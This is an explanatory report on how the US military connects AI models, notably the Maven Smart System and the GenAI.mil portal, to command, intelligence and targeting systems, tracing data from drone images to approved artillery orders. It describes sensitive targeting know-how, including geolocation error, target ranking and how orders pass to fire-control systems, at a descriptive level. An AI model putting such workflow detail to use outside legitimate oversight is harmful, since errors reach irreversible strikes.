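# Integrating AI models into military command, intelligence and functional systems

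## What systems do commanders and analysts already use?

Command and control (C2) is the exercise of authority by a commander over assigned forces, along with the staff, procedures and software that make it possible. Most of the daily work involves handling information. A headquarters collects reports about its own troops and the enemy, works out what they mean, chooses a plan and sends orders to the units that will carry it out. Armed forces are now connecting the software that staff use for this work to AI models, which are programs that learn from data how to turn an input into an output. The result is an AI-enabled decision-support system (AI-DSS), which is software that uses AI to gather, interpret and share information for a human decision, and to help carry out that decision.

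Ukraine has a system called Delta, Israel has Gospel and Lavender, and China is experimenting with its own, according to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The best-documented system is the Maven Smart System (MSS), which Palantir builds. It is the US military's main AI-enabled platform for intelligence, targeting and command.

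### The work of a headquarters

No commander of a large force can read every report, so a staff reads them. Western armies divide the staff into numbered sections: 1 for personnel, 2 for intelligence, 3 for operations, 4 for logistics, 5 for plans and 6 for communications. A letter before the number shows the level of the headquarters. The J2 is the intelligence section of a joint headquarters, which commands forces from several services. The G2 does the same job in an army division or corps, and the S2 in a brigade or battalion.

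Intelligence sections work in a cycle. The commander states what they need to know. Staff then assign drones, satellites, listening posts or patrols to find out, and specialists make the results usable, for example by translating an intercepted call or marking the vehicles in a photograph. Analysts judge what the material means and pass their conclusions to the people who need them, whose next questions start the cycle again. Doctrines divide the cycle into different numbers of steps, but the order is nearly always the same.

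This work produces a few routine documents. In a situation report, a unit tells its superiors where it is, what it has done and what condition it is in. An intelligence summary covers enemy activity over a set period and gives the analysts' view of what the enemy will do next. A target list ranks the things the force may attack. An order sets out what subordinate units must do, usually under five fixed headings (situation, mission, execution, supply, and command and communications), and a shorter fragmentary order amends it when circumstances change. One enemy gun battery may appear in all four documents in a day. A forward unit reports it, the intelligence section includes it in the summary, a targeting team adds it to the list, and an order assigns it to the artillery. A workflow is a fixed sequence of steps, people and documents, like this one, that a headquarters uses to turn information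 into a decision and an order.

Much of this work does not involve firing weapons. *Artificial Intelligence Beyond Weapons* (Grand-Clément, 2023), written for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, draws on published studies, interviews and an expert workshop to identify 18 tasks that come before the selection and engagement of a target. Eight belong to command and control, seven to information management, two to logistics and one to training. The list is meant as an analytical framework, not as any country's doctrine. The tasks range from summarizing an analysis or planning the transport of equipment, which are far removed from a strike, to choosing a weapon and estimating harm to civilians, which come right before one.

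### Three kinds of software

Staff do these jobs in separate programs, which fall roughly into three groups. Command-and-control systems show where forces are and carry plans and orders between headquarters. The Global Command and Control System–Joint, a long-serving American example, is built around a common operating picture, a shared, continuously updated display of friendly forces, enemy forces and other relevant facts. Intelligence systems, such as the US Army's Distributed Common Ground System, take in sensor data and reports so that analysts can search, compare and interpret them.

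Each functional tool serves one military function. The Army and Marine Corps direct their artillery through the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS). For decades, the Air Force has used the Theater Battle Management Core System to build the air tasking order, the document that assigns every air mission over a 24-hour period.

The groups partly overlap, since directing artillery is itself a form of command, but the difference matters. A former senior US defence official quoted in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) called a platform for command and control and one for intelligence, shared awareness and the operating picture "two fundamentally different things". On an intelligence platform, software proposes targets for people to review, while on a command platform the force can do its targeting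 in the software itself. Maven started as an intelligence project and has since been moving into the other two groups.

### Moving data by hand

These programs developed separately, many with their own data formats. Before MSS, analysts might consult several disconnected systems for one question and carry printouts between terminals in different places, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies' *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. In his *Written Statement for the Record* to Congress in May 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described a workflow of PowerPoint slides, with analysts "swiveling between eight disconnected screens". In a demonstration that March, he had spoken of "eight or nine systems, where humans were literally moving detections left and right". In September, Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s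 everything app* (2026) gave the number of systems MSS had replaced as "six, eight, ten". That looks like a rough estimate, and the true number presumably varies between headquarters.

Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, said in a March 2026 interview quoted by CSIS that staff used to spend about 97 percent of their time getting the data together and about 3 percent analysing it. This is one man's recollection, and he has an obvious interest in the contrast, but it does explain why the Pentagon cares so much about integration. If his figures are right, a model that did all the analysis instantly would save three hours in every hundred, while halving the time spent gathering data would save more than 48.

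Independent descriptions of particular workflows are consistent with this, though they give no percentages. In air planning, staff have about 24 hours of a 72-hour cycle to agree on a prioritised list of targets. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that staff have recently done most of this work in Excel spreadsheets and PowerPoint slides, which take a long time to make and are notoriously hard to keep consistent with one another. If a copy is out of date, an aircraft may attack the wrong place or friendly troops. In ammunition supply, artillery units' stock reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate, and planners reconcile them by voice, email and chat.

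Manual re-entry, the retyping of information from one system into another, takes minutes each time, risks a mistyped coordinate, and produces a copy that is out of date as soon as somebody changes the original. Even a very capable AI model does not fix this by itself. Stanley told Congress that the best computer-vision models in the world "mean nothing inside a broken workflow", and that the Maven team made progress only once its engineers sat with the users and studied how they made decisions.

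### Two kinds of model

A computer-vision model detects objects in a photograph or a frame of video. It gives each object a label (truck, aircraft, launcher), a position in the image and usually a confidence score for the label. In MSS, the object appears inside a yellow box on the user's screen, and an analyst reviews the label. Developers often train these models on imagery from the field in which the models will operate. The models are attractive because they can process large volumes of imagery. In 2022, the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to look through one day of the company's imagery.

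Large language models learn from web pages, books, computer code and other text, and they produce text such as summaries of reports, answers to typed questions, draft paragraphs of orders, and software. Sean Batir, a former Maven chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which handles imagery for the US government, has described two further uses. One is helping analysts to interpret an enemy's intentions and to develop courses of action, the alternative plans that a staff gives its commander to compare. The other is finding patterns over time in thousands of detections from vision models.

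A summary is harder to check than a yellow box on an image. An analyst who doubts the box can look at the picture underneath it, but to check a summary of fifty reports, the analyst has to go back to the reports, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

### Maven from 2017 to 2025

Project Maven began in 2017 using only computer vision. Analysts at the time typically spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video, and the Pentagon wanted models that would alert them when something of interest appeared. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested against the company's part in military AI, and Palantir took its place shortly afterwards. "Maven" now refers to the wider programme, including the recognition models, while the Maven Smart System (MSS) is the software platform that displays the models' output alongside data from many other sources.

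The XVIII Airborne Corps, a US Army headquarters, first experimented with the MSS platform in August 2020. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan described the test as showing "the art of the possible", but Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that it did not go especially well. Even so, by 2022 the corps had made MSS a central part of its targeting.

In 2022 the Pentagon also began to divide responsibility for Maven. The NGA took the imagery work, including producing the vision models, while the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) paid for the MSS licences and managed the text functions. In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year, $480 million contract with Palantir for MSS. The contract initially covered five combatant commands, which are the headquarters that run US operations in a region or a specialty such as transport. A year later the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to nearly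 $1.3 billion.

In November 2024, Palantir announced that it would bring Claude, a language model from the AI company Anthropic, to classified networks through its own platform. According to CSIS, Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to deploy its models on classified networks, and Claude powered MSS's language functions up to the time CSIS published its explainer. By then, Anthropic and the Pentagon were in dispute over the terms of use.

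US allies have also bought Maven. NATO's communications agency completed its purchase of a NATO version on 25 March 2025, according to Wikipedia's article *Project Maven*. That version reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026, according to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). It is cleared to run on NATO's classified network and works with models from the French company Mistral AI and from Meta. Poland became a national customer on 27 November 2026 with a five-year contract worth about $300 million, the Romanian outlet caleaeuropeana.ro reported in *Ar fi stupid să nu-l folosim* (2026).

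### Users and official status in 2026

The director of the NGA put the number of active Maven Smart System (MSS) users at 20,000 in 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports later figures from James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, who told a conference that about 50,000 people used it in January 2026 and over 100,000 by 22 September. Mazol linked the growth to Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran that began in February. Officials credit MSS with a large part in the campaign's targeting.

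The timing does not fit that account neatly. In mid-May, well after the campaign had begun, Stanley still gave Congress a figure of "over 50 thousand", so either most of the growth came over the summer or the May figure was already out of date. Mazol also did not explain what counts as using the system, which could mean anything from opening an account once to working in it daily. The Marine Corps has been more precise. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some 5,500 Marines used MSS in the month before an August training summit. Since 1 October the Marines' licence has covered all their commands, including the reserves, so totals based on accounts will probably keep rising even if use does not.

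The system's formal status is less clear. On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make MSS a program of record by the end of September. A program of record is an approved acquisition programme with its own line in the defence budget and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan. Probasco told DefenseScoop that the label matters to users because it prompts the services to organise training and maintenance. Feinberg's memo contained almost two dozen instructions, including one to transfer MSS administration from the NGA to the CDAO. It also allowed the undersecretariat for research and engineering to adjust the timetable if any task threatened delivery to users, as DefenseScoop reported in *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026).

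It is not publicly known whether the change took effect on time. In May Stanley described the transition as still under way. In August a Pentagon official said only that the department was "continuing to evaluate programmatic options" (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director*, 2026). One article from after the deadline, Prior's *Palantir Technologies (NASDAQ* (2026), states that the Pentagon has designated MSS a program of record. But it is a short piece for investors that cites no document and gives no date, and it may be restating the March order. Some of the confusion may come from the shared name, since the NGA's side of Maven became a program of record in November 2023.

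The administration has asked Congress for more than $1.5 billion to widen access to MSS in fiscal 2027, but the request does not establish the system's status. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that on 13 November the Pentagon renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office and promised that existing programmes would continue without interruption. Eleven days later, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) could still cite only the directive. An anonymous source told Vincent that the programme director appointed that summer had left the post, and Pentagon spokespersons declined to confirm who now runs MSS.

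## How does an integrated model differ from one that staff consult separately?

An integrated model reads from the systems staff already use and delivers its output inside them, whereas staff using a standalone tool enter information and transfer the answer by hand. A US officer in 2026 may use both. MSS contains integrated models, and its map of forces shows objects that a model has detected. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's web portal to commercial language models, is mainly a standalone tool that staff use through a chat window.

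An integrated model differs from one that staff consult separately in how it is connected to other systems, and the same model can serve in either role. Claude ran inside MSS, and in December 2025 officials planned to offer Claude on GenAI.mil as well. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic ended that plan, according to DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026).

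### Four levels of connection

Integration ranges from a chat window to software that sends orders, and a product can move along this range over time. Four levels cover most cases. They are not official categories, and one platform may work at several levels at once.

The lowest level of integration is a separate chat portal. The user types a question or uploads files, and the answer appears only on that user's screen. If the user copies a sentence elsewhere, the prompt, files and any citations stay behind in the conversation. An error spreads only if the user passes it on, but the user is also the only person who can notice it.

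At the next level, an assistant can read live data. When somebody asks a question, software around the model queries a database or a sensor feed and passes the results to the model. Provenance, the record of which sources, model and people produced a piece of information and when, can be better than in a chat portal, because the software can log which records it fetched and when. But the model may search the wrong table or leave out a category, and the answer will look just as complete as a correct one. The same faulty query can mislead everyone who asks a similar question. The people who maintain the data would spot the mistake most easily, but normally only the person who asked sees the answer.

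Claude's role on classified networks seems to have been close to this. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown researcher and former Pentagon official, described it as more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent. It sat "on top" of existing software, appeared only in certain places and had no connection to anything that could launch a weapon.

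An assistant that reads many data sets can also reveal more than any one of them contains. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Garrett Lee, a sales executive at Broadcom's security business, describes a hypothetical system with access to maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployments, each properly protected. Someone asks which units will struggle over the next 60 days, and the answer lists vulnerabilities that no single document contained. Lee sells protection against such risks, but Olness (2026), a Pentagon official with no such commercial interest, gives the same warning. *Demystifying GenAI.mil & WDP for Standards Research*, Olness's briefing for technical staff, cautions that unclassified data sets can add up to a classified picture.

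Integration goes a step further with write-back, in which the software stores a model's output in another system for other people or programs to use. A detected vehicle, for example, becomes a symbol on the common operating picture, where everyone with access sees it, including people who never queried a model. They did not see how the model produced the answer, so they depend on whatever provenance the designers attached to the symbol. An error can pass from there into target lists, briefings and the input of other models. Far more people could notice the error, such as a patrol leader who drove past the spot an hour ago, but it is less certain that they would report it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that staff may check less if they think the system "already cross-checks everything".

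At the highest level, the model's output creates a message or an order in another system, but only after an authorised person approves it. MSS already works this way with artillery. After approval, it passes the target information and the fire order to AFATDS, the Army and Marine Corps artillery system. The gun crew sees a formatted order without the images and reports behind it. Military message formats often leave little room for such background. The air tasking order, for example, has a rigid format with limited space for free text. An error at this level can lead to an irreversible strike, and the approver is probably the last person with both the evidence and the authority to stop it.

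Deeper integration does not always mean higher stakes. If an integrated model orders the wrong spare parts, a truck driver may waste an afternoon, while an answer from a chatbot that staff consult separately can shape a war plan if a general believes it.

### Six functions of a decision-support system

In a July 2026 study from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list what a fully connected system does. They define an AI-DSS as software that performs six functions. The first two columns below follow their definition, and the third applies it to a chat portal with no outside connections.

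| Function | What an AI-DSS does | A standalone chat portal |
|---|---|---|
| Ingest | Takes in many kinds of data in near real time and links them in one knowledge base | Accepts uploaded files, which go out of date |
| Generate | Produces information suited to the user's job, such as which units will soon run short of ammunition | Does this with whatever the user supplies |
| Enable | Lets users build their own displays, reports and workflows | Offers custom assistants and drafts reports, but has no live display |
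| Automate | Carries out steps that follow a decision, such as writing and sending orders | Drafts the text; a person sends it |
| Share | Gives other authorised users the same knowledge base, filtered by what they may see | Lacks this |
| Interface | Exchanges data directly with existing systems, so that nobody retypes it | Lacks this |

The definition requires all six functions, so a chat portal doesn't meet it, no matter how good its model is. Access to live data would fix the portal's ingest function and half of its interface function. Storing results in the shared picture would add sharing, and sending approved orders would complete the rest. Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told a cybersecurity summit in September that the aim for MSS is a "golden thread" of data running from sensors to decisions to action, Defense One reported.

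MSS fits the definition well because Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco used it as their baseline. The definition requires all six functions, so a platform that put model output on every commander's map but sent no orders would not qualify, even though its users would face most of the same risks as users of MSS. The levels of connection are therefore more useful for judging risk, while the six functions are a good checklist of what a portal would still need.

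### GenAI.mil as the standalone case

The Pentagon opened its GenAI.mil portal in December 2025 with a government version of Google's Gemini. Users log in with a Pentagon access card, and Gemini can use Google Search, according to Federal Times' *Pentagon taps Google Gemini, launches new site to boost AI use* (2025). On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added versions of ChatGPT and Grok. The portal offers chat, file uploads and custom assistants, and ChatGPT has project folders that keep files and conversations together for months. More models will follow, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

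Paperwork is a typical task for a standalone model. Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, gave the example of a hypothetical user who has to report to Congress every year (DefenseScoop, June 2026). The user uploads all the papers to the portal and gets a draft in five hours instead of 200. The figures are illustrative, not measured, but the example fairly represents standalone use, in which a person gathers the papers, uploads them and takes the draft away.

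The portal's rules keep it out of much intelligence work. According to Olness, users may enter sensitive unclassified material but not classified data or personal or health records. That may change. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary, said in September that the Pentagon would also put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*).

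Mazol also said that 1.7 million of the Pentagon's 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, about half a million of them nearly every day. Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a weekly figure larger than Mazol's total. Mazol's number was probably out of date, since the Pentagon had already given it to the press three weeks earlier (Fortune, 2026). The two officials may also have counted users differently. Either way, GenAI.mil has many times more users than MSS.

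Whether the portal still counts as standalone depends on who is using it and when. *Improved but incomplete*, a DefenseScoop opinion piece by Silas Schaeffer, a contractor at the Joint Personnel Recovery Agency, described its limits before ChatGPT and Grok were added. Schaeffer had built an assistant that writes a brief on personnel recovery news every morning, but it could not email the brief to him or his team. It could use public sources and uploaded files, but not his office's email or SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system. The portal also could not produce a spreadsheet file, so people copied out the raw text and built the spreadsheet themselves. It had a programming interface for connecting other software, but the interface often failed.

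The Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) gave a quite different description of the assistant-builder Schaeffer used. Its official announcement, *Launch of Agent Designer*, promised assistants that could "ingest various data sources" and "be shared with teams". Both accounts can be true, because an uploaded file is a data source and Schaeffer could share his assistant by adding colleagues one at a time.

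Since then the Pentagon has begun to connect the portal to other data. The firmest evidence concerns policy documents. In June the CDAO (2026) announced that it was closing the search engine GAMECHANGER and adding its library of more than 50,000 defence policy documents to GenAI.mil. Users were to get a trial version on 26 June and the full version later in the summer. They would no longer have to upload a regulation to ask about it, though access to a library of regulations is very different from access to a live data feed.

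Olness makes the bigger claim that GenAI.mil can query the War Data Platform, the Pentagon's central store of logistics, finance, personnel and readiness data. The model inherits the user's permissions, so it cannot fetch data that the user is not allowed to open. Olness says this is "happening now" on the unclassified network, and he tells users to check the model's summaries against the source data. But he labels some of his examples "visionary", and a backup slide reproduces the prompt used to start creating the briefing, apparently with an AI tool. He also works in a standards office, which runs neither system. His slides are decent evidence that a connection exists, but only weak evidence that many people have it.

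Other officials have been less definite. When the Marine Corps adopted GenAI.mil, it listed links to its own data and other enterprise systems as future improvements but gave no firm dates, according to MeriTalk's *Marine Corps Adopts GenAI.mil Platform*. In September, Stanley said the Pentagon was looking at how to change its approach to integrating agents, Harper reported. A month later his deputy, Andrew Mapes, cited the portal as a way to bring models to existing data, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026). Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, has said his team builds tools for military units using GenAI.mil, MSS and the War Data Platform, but he has not said whether any one tool combines all three.

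Most GenAI.mil users probably still have a chat portal, and some can query Pentagon data through it. None of these accounts describes the portal putting answers on a common operating picture or sending orders. But little information is public, and Vincent reported in November that experts were urging the office responsible to publish more, as it used to.

### One question, two routes

Suppose an analyst wants to know how many vehicles have left an enemy depot since yesterday. A vision model counted 40 vehicles in yesterday's satellite image and 31 in today's. The images are commercial and unclassified, so the analyst is allowed to use GenAI.mil.

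With a standalone model, the analyst exports both lists of detections, uploads them and asks the question. The model subtracts one count from the other and returns the answer that nine vehicles have left. The analyst pastes the sentence into a slide, and a colleague retypes it in the evening intelligence summary. The number now appears in two documents, neither of which includes the image times or the fact that a chatbot did the subtraction.

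The figure of nine could be wrong. The analyst may have uploaded the wrong day's list, or cloud may have hidden part of the depot this morning. Even two perfect counts give only the net change, so if 14 vehicles left and five arrived, the total still falls by nine. A good model might point out that vehicles could also have arrived, but it could not detect the cloud because it has only the lists.

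On the integrated route, the analyst types the same question into the platform. The software finds the depot in its ontology, a data model that represents real things and the links between them, and retrieves the detections inside the depot's boundary at both times. The model again answers nine, but with links to the two images. The analyst opens today's image, sees cloud over the northern vehicle park, changes the answer to "up to nine, part of site obscured" and approves it. The platform stores the estimate in the depot's record, which both the map and the evening summary draw on. If a clearer image then shows six of the missing vehicles still parked, one correction updates both, whereas on the standalone route somebody would have to remember every document that contains the original number.

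The best argument for integration is that copying text out of a separate chat window is risky, even though people often consider the window the cautious choice because it isn't connected to other systems. Copying removes the provenance that a later reader would need to catch a mistake. It also leaves outdated copies behind, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that somebody may keep working from an old target list after staff have moved a target to the no-strike list.

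If the analyst approves the first answer without opening the image, integration does more damage than the chatbot would have. The map shows the departure of nine vehicles as a fact, and the platform drafts a request for a drone to search the road for them. The officer who approves the request sees that it agrees with the map, but this doesn't confirm the count, because the map and the request both rely on it. Correcting the record later won't recover the drone's flying time or alert a planner who copied the number into a notebook.

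Integrated systems can keep provenance, but only if their designers attach the sources and people open them. In a chat portal, a mistake spreads only when somebody copies it, but that is a weak safeguard because anyone can paste a paragraph without reading it. A second opinion helps more. Lopez reports in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that the Pentagon promotes the portal's three models as a way to get "a first, second and third opinion". Asking all three could expose an error in one model's reasoning. If the analyst uploads the wrong list, though, all three models will probably give the same wrong answer, nine.

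### Where the line blurs

A chatbot is technically a standalone tool, but when someone pastes its answer into a commander's briefing, the answer reaches as many people as an integrated model's output and may affect the decision as much as anything on the map. It comes with only as much information about its source as that person chose to include. The remedy can be as simple as a line on the slide that names the model, the source files and the time.

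Schaeffer's morning brief is harder to classify because he did not have to request it each day. It still counted as standalone because he had to collect and forward the text himself, which gave him a chance to read it first. Emailing it automatically would remove that chance without giving the model access to any new data. The team would receive a brief that nobody had requested that day and perhaps nobody had read. They might notice a false item, but they would be much less likely to notice a missing one because they would not know what to look for. For this kind of product, how it is delivered matters more than what data the model can access. It is useful to ask what happens to the output if nobody does anything, since text in a chat portal stays there while an automatic brief goes to the whole team.

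A ranked list of targets or supply requests can become the decision in practice if staff accept the top item every time. An officer still formally chooses, but the approval step adds delay without adding judgement. This may happen because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have raised doubts, or simply because the list is usually right. A confidence score beside each item is not enough to show whether the ranking is reliable, since Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that image classifiers can be wrong with high confidence. A headquarters could learn more by using its own records to count how often staff change the order of the list and check whether those changes turned out to be right.

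## How is a model connected to existing military systems?

About ten steps lie between a drone's camera and an order to an artillery unit, and AI models perform only two or three of them. Ordinary software does most of the others, moving data between systems, changing its format and recording what people decide. The details of how MSS does this are secret, but it runs on the Palantir Platform, according to unpublished company documents that CSIS reviewed. Palantir publishes manuals for developers who build on that platform. The manuals show what the software allows, though a headquarters may have set it up differently.

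### From a drone image to an order

When a drone photographs a howitzer, the image reaches the platform through a data connector, a program that engineers write to receive data from a source and pass it on. MSS at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, CSIS reports. One connector can serve many devices. The American company Picogrid has linked its Legion software to MSS, so that live data from drones and other field sensors reaches command centres, according to NextGen Defense.

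Next, software converts the data to a common format. The drone's position may arrive as latitude and longitude, and a patrol's report as a military grid reference. Height is especially easy to get wrong because a device may measure it from sea level, from the ground or from the ellipsoid, the smooth mathematical surface that GPS uses. Palantir's *Create Target*, the manual page on how outside software adds a target to the platform, has a separate field for each type of height. If a programmer confuses sea level with the ellipsoid, the target's recorded height can be wrong by tens of metres.

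The howitzer's position has to be calculated, because the drone reports only its own position and the direction its camera points. One method extends a line from the camera through the howitzer's pixels until it meets a digital model of the terrain. Unmanned Systems Technology (2026) reports that Army operators have tried this with a program called OpenAthena, using inexpensive drones with ordinary cameras, and used the results in simulated artillery missions that involved AFATDS. The accuracy of the estimate depends heavily on the viewing angle. Over flat ground, a drone 100 metres up sees a howitzer 1,000 metres away at less than six degrees below the horizon, and a one-degree error in that angle moves the estimated position by 150 to 210 metres. If the drone looks down at 45 degrees, the same error moves it by less than four metres.

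A vision model that finds a howitzer in an image gives it a label and a confidence score, such as 0.91. Palantir's *Overhead CV Detection* defines a record for detections in satellite and other overhead imagery. The record has fields for the object type, the model, the area on the ground and the confidence, which appears as HIGH, MEDIUM or LOW, and it can link to the image. Someone has to choose the score cut-offs for these levels. If 0.91 counts as HIGH, an analyst who sees only that word can't tell it from 0.99.

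The platform may already have a record of this howitzer, because a patrol reported one nearby an hour ago. Software compares the type, time and position in the two reports. If each position is accurate to about 50 metres, the combined error is about 71 metres (the square root of 50² + 50²), so two reports 60 metres apart could easily refer to the same gun, though they could also refer to two guns in one battery. Merging reports of two different guns removes a real howitzer from the map, and failing to merge two reports of the same gun adds one that does not exist.

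An analyst then opens the image and confirms, corrects or rejects the label. If the analyst confirms it, the howitzer appears as a confirmed symbol on the common operating picture, and staff can decide what to do about it.

If users want to attack, an algorithm in MSS proposes and ranks the available weapons and aircraft. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, users compare the options by time to strike, distance and fuel, according to CSIS. The ranking formula is not public. A simple one would drop every unit that is out of range or lacks the right ammunition and sort the rest by time, which requires no AI. Staff can see why explicit rules like these produced an answer, which is much harder with a model that turns raw data straight into a recommendation. Park, Shim and Kim want to keep this advantage in South Korean planning software (*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action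 Generation System*, 2026).

An officer with the right authority then selects an option and approves it. The platform fills in a fixed-format message and sends it to the artillery's own system. The firing unit reports that it has fired and how many rounds it used, but another analyst has to check a new image to establish whether it hit the howitzer. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the XVIII Airborne Corps developed MSS, reports that the system can store that analyst's damage assessment. A destroyed howitzer stays on the map until someone links the new image to the old record.

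### The ontology

Every step in this sequence reads or changes the same stored objects. An ordinary database would keep information about the howitzer in separate tables for detections, patrol reports and targets. The ontology joins those rows into a single object. Palantir's *Ontology building* distinguishes the parts that represent the world (objects, their properties and their links) from the parts that govern change (actions, functions and security rules).

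The howitzer might look like this. The values are invented, but the structure follows Palantir's public documentation.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Fields | Type: towed howitzer. Position, with an error of 20 metres. Last seen: 09:40. Status: confirmed. Security label. |
| Links | The drone image, the model's detection, the patrol's report, the enemy battery it belongs to, any target records |
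| Permitted actions | An analyst may correct the type or merge two records of one gun. A targeting officer may nominate it as a target. A fires officer may choose a unit to attack it. |

The howitzer and the target are separate objects. Palantir's *Target* defines a target as a single attempt to have an effect on something, so several targets may refer to the same howitzer during a war. Each target may have many proposed solutions but only one selected. If an attack on Monday misses, staff can close that target and open a new one on Thursday without losing the howitzer's history.

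Users change objects through actions. Palantir's *Action types* describes an action as a single transaction with its own rules, checks on who may use it, and side effects such as notifications. For example, an action called "Nominate as a target" could check that the user is a targeting officer, create the target, link it to the howitzer and alert the fires staff. The platform stores the change and shows it in every application that uses the howitzer object. By default, a target moves through five stages: identified, prioritised, in coordination, in execution and complete.

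The same structure can hold good provenance. *Create Target* includes fields for the model behind a detection, its instructions, the software version, the time and the reasons for the detection. The sample values describe a language model with the instruction "Identify potential targets in the area." But these fields are all optional. Outside software must supply only a name, a board (the list the target goes on), a stage and security settings, so a target can enter the platform with a correct security label and no record of why anyone thinks it is a target. A headquarters that wants the reasons every time has to write its own rule requiring them.

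### Attaching a language model

The software around a language model has to supply it with data and carry out the actions specified in its output, because the model can't open a database or send a message on its own.

Retrieval is one way to supply data to the model. The software cuts documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. It does the same with the user's question, finds the passages with the most similar numbers and gives them to the model along with the question. This works well for asking what an order says about crossing a river, but badly for asking how many enemy howitzers are active, because the search returns only a few of the passages about howitzers and the rest never reach the model.

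For questions like that, developers give the model tools, which are functions with a name, a description and a set of inputs. If an officer asks which friendly batteries can reach the howitzer, the process runs as follows:

1. The model writes a short structured request for a list of batteries, with their positions and ammunition.
2. The software checks the request, runs it and returns the results as text.
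3. The model requests a second function, which calculates the ranges.
4. The model writes an answer from the two sets of results.

Fixed code calculates the ranges, which is more dependable than letting a language model do the arithmetic. Palantir's *Tools* lists six types of tool, including queries that filter and count objects, functions that run code, and actions that change the ontology. Developers choose which object types the model can query and which of their properties it can see.

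The user's own permissions also limit what a model can retrieve. When an outside application connects to the defence ontology, Palantir issues it a digital key that covers only the objects that both the application and its user may access. As a result, two officers can ask the same question and get different answers. For example, one officer learns that there is a howitzer in a valley, while the other gets the answer "none found" because the only evidence is an intercepted call that this officer is not allowed to see. Unless the designers add a warning, the second officer can't tell whether the valley is empty or the record is hidden.

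A model that only reads from a system poses less risk than one that can also act in it. A developer can configure an action to run automatically or only after the user confirms it. For commands that operate other Palantir applications, automatic running is off by default, and the user approves or rejects each one, according to Palantir's *Use commands as tools in AIP Agent Studio*. In *AIP Analyst*, another Palantir tool, actions always need approval and users can reverse them afterwards. Users can undo a change to an entry in the ontology this way, but they can't recall a message that has already reached a gun.

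Palantir's AI tools run inside the platform's existing audit controls, according to Palantir's *AIP overview*, and users can open a view of the model's reasoning beneath an answer. An investigator should trust the logged tool requests and results more than the written reasoning, because a language model's explanation does not always match how it reached its answer.

In MSS, Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP) is the layer that does all this. Drawing on the unpublished documents, CSIS describes three of its tools. Maven Threads lets users analyse documents they upload, much as in a chat portal. Maven Agent Studio lets a headquarters build assistants that use the headquarters' own information and tools. Maven Logic is a no-code tool for building, testing and releasing functions that use a language model. A staff could use it to make a function that extracts the unit, place and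 time from every incoming report, and other applications could then call that function. Palantir has since renamed the general version of Agent Studio, and Palantir's *AIP Chatbot Studio* now calls the agents "chatbots".

Most public evidence on how these tools work in practice comes from Palantir. In a 2023 company demonstration, an analyst asked an assistant about the battlefield and then carried out parts of its plan, but the scenario was invented and the features were still planned. A Palantir blog post in March 2026 went further, according to CSIS, describing how detections from drone sensors flowed into MSS and an AIP agent used them to suggest next steps.

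### Message standards

An army connecting a model to existing systems has to work with radios, aircraft and allied headquarters that it can't change, or can't change quickly, whereas a company connecting two of its own programs can usually change one of them. The military systems exchange messages in formats that committees agreed on, in some cases decades ago, and each format carries only certain kinds of information.

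| Standard | What it carries |
|---|---|
| STANAG 4609 | Drone video, with the time, the aircraft's position and the camera's direction |
| National Imagery Transmission Format (NITF) | Still images, with location and security information |
| MIL-STD-2525 | Codes for the symbols on military maps |
| Cursor on Target | Short messages that state what something is, where it is and when |
| Link 16 J-series | Positions and identities of objects, and orders to aircraft, ships and air defences |
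| Joint Range Extension Applications Protocol (JREAP) | J-series messages over satellite links or ordinary networks, beyond the range of the radios |
| Variable Message Format (VMF) | Requests for artillery fire, position reports and other short messages over slow radio links |
| US Message Text Format (USMTF) | Structured text such as the air tasking order and the airspace control order |
| JC3IEDM (STANAG 5525) | Plans, orders and unit data passed between allied command systems |
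| Artillery Systems Cooperation Activities (ASCA) | Fire missions and target data passed between different countries' artillery systems |

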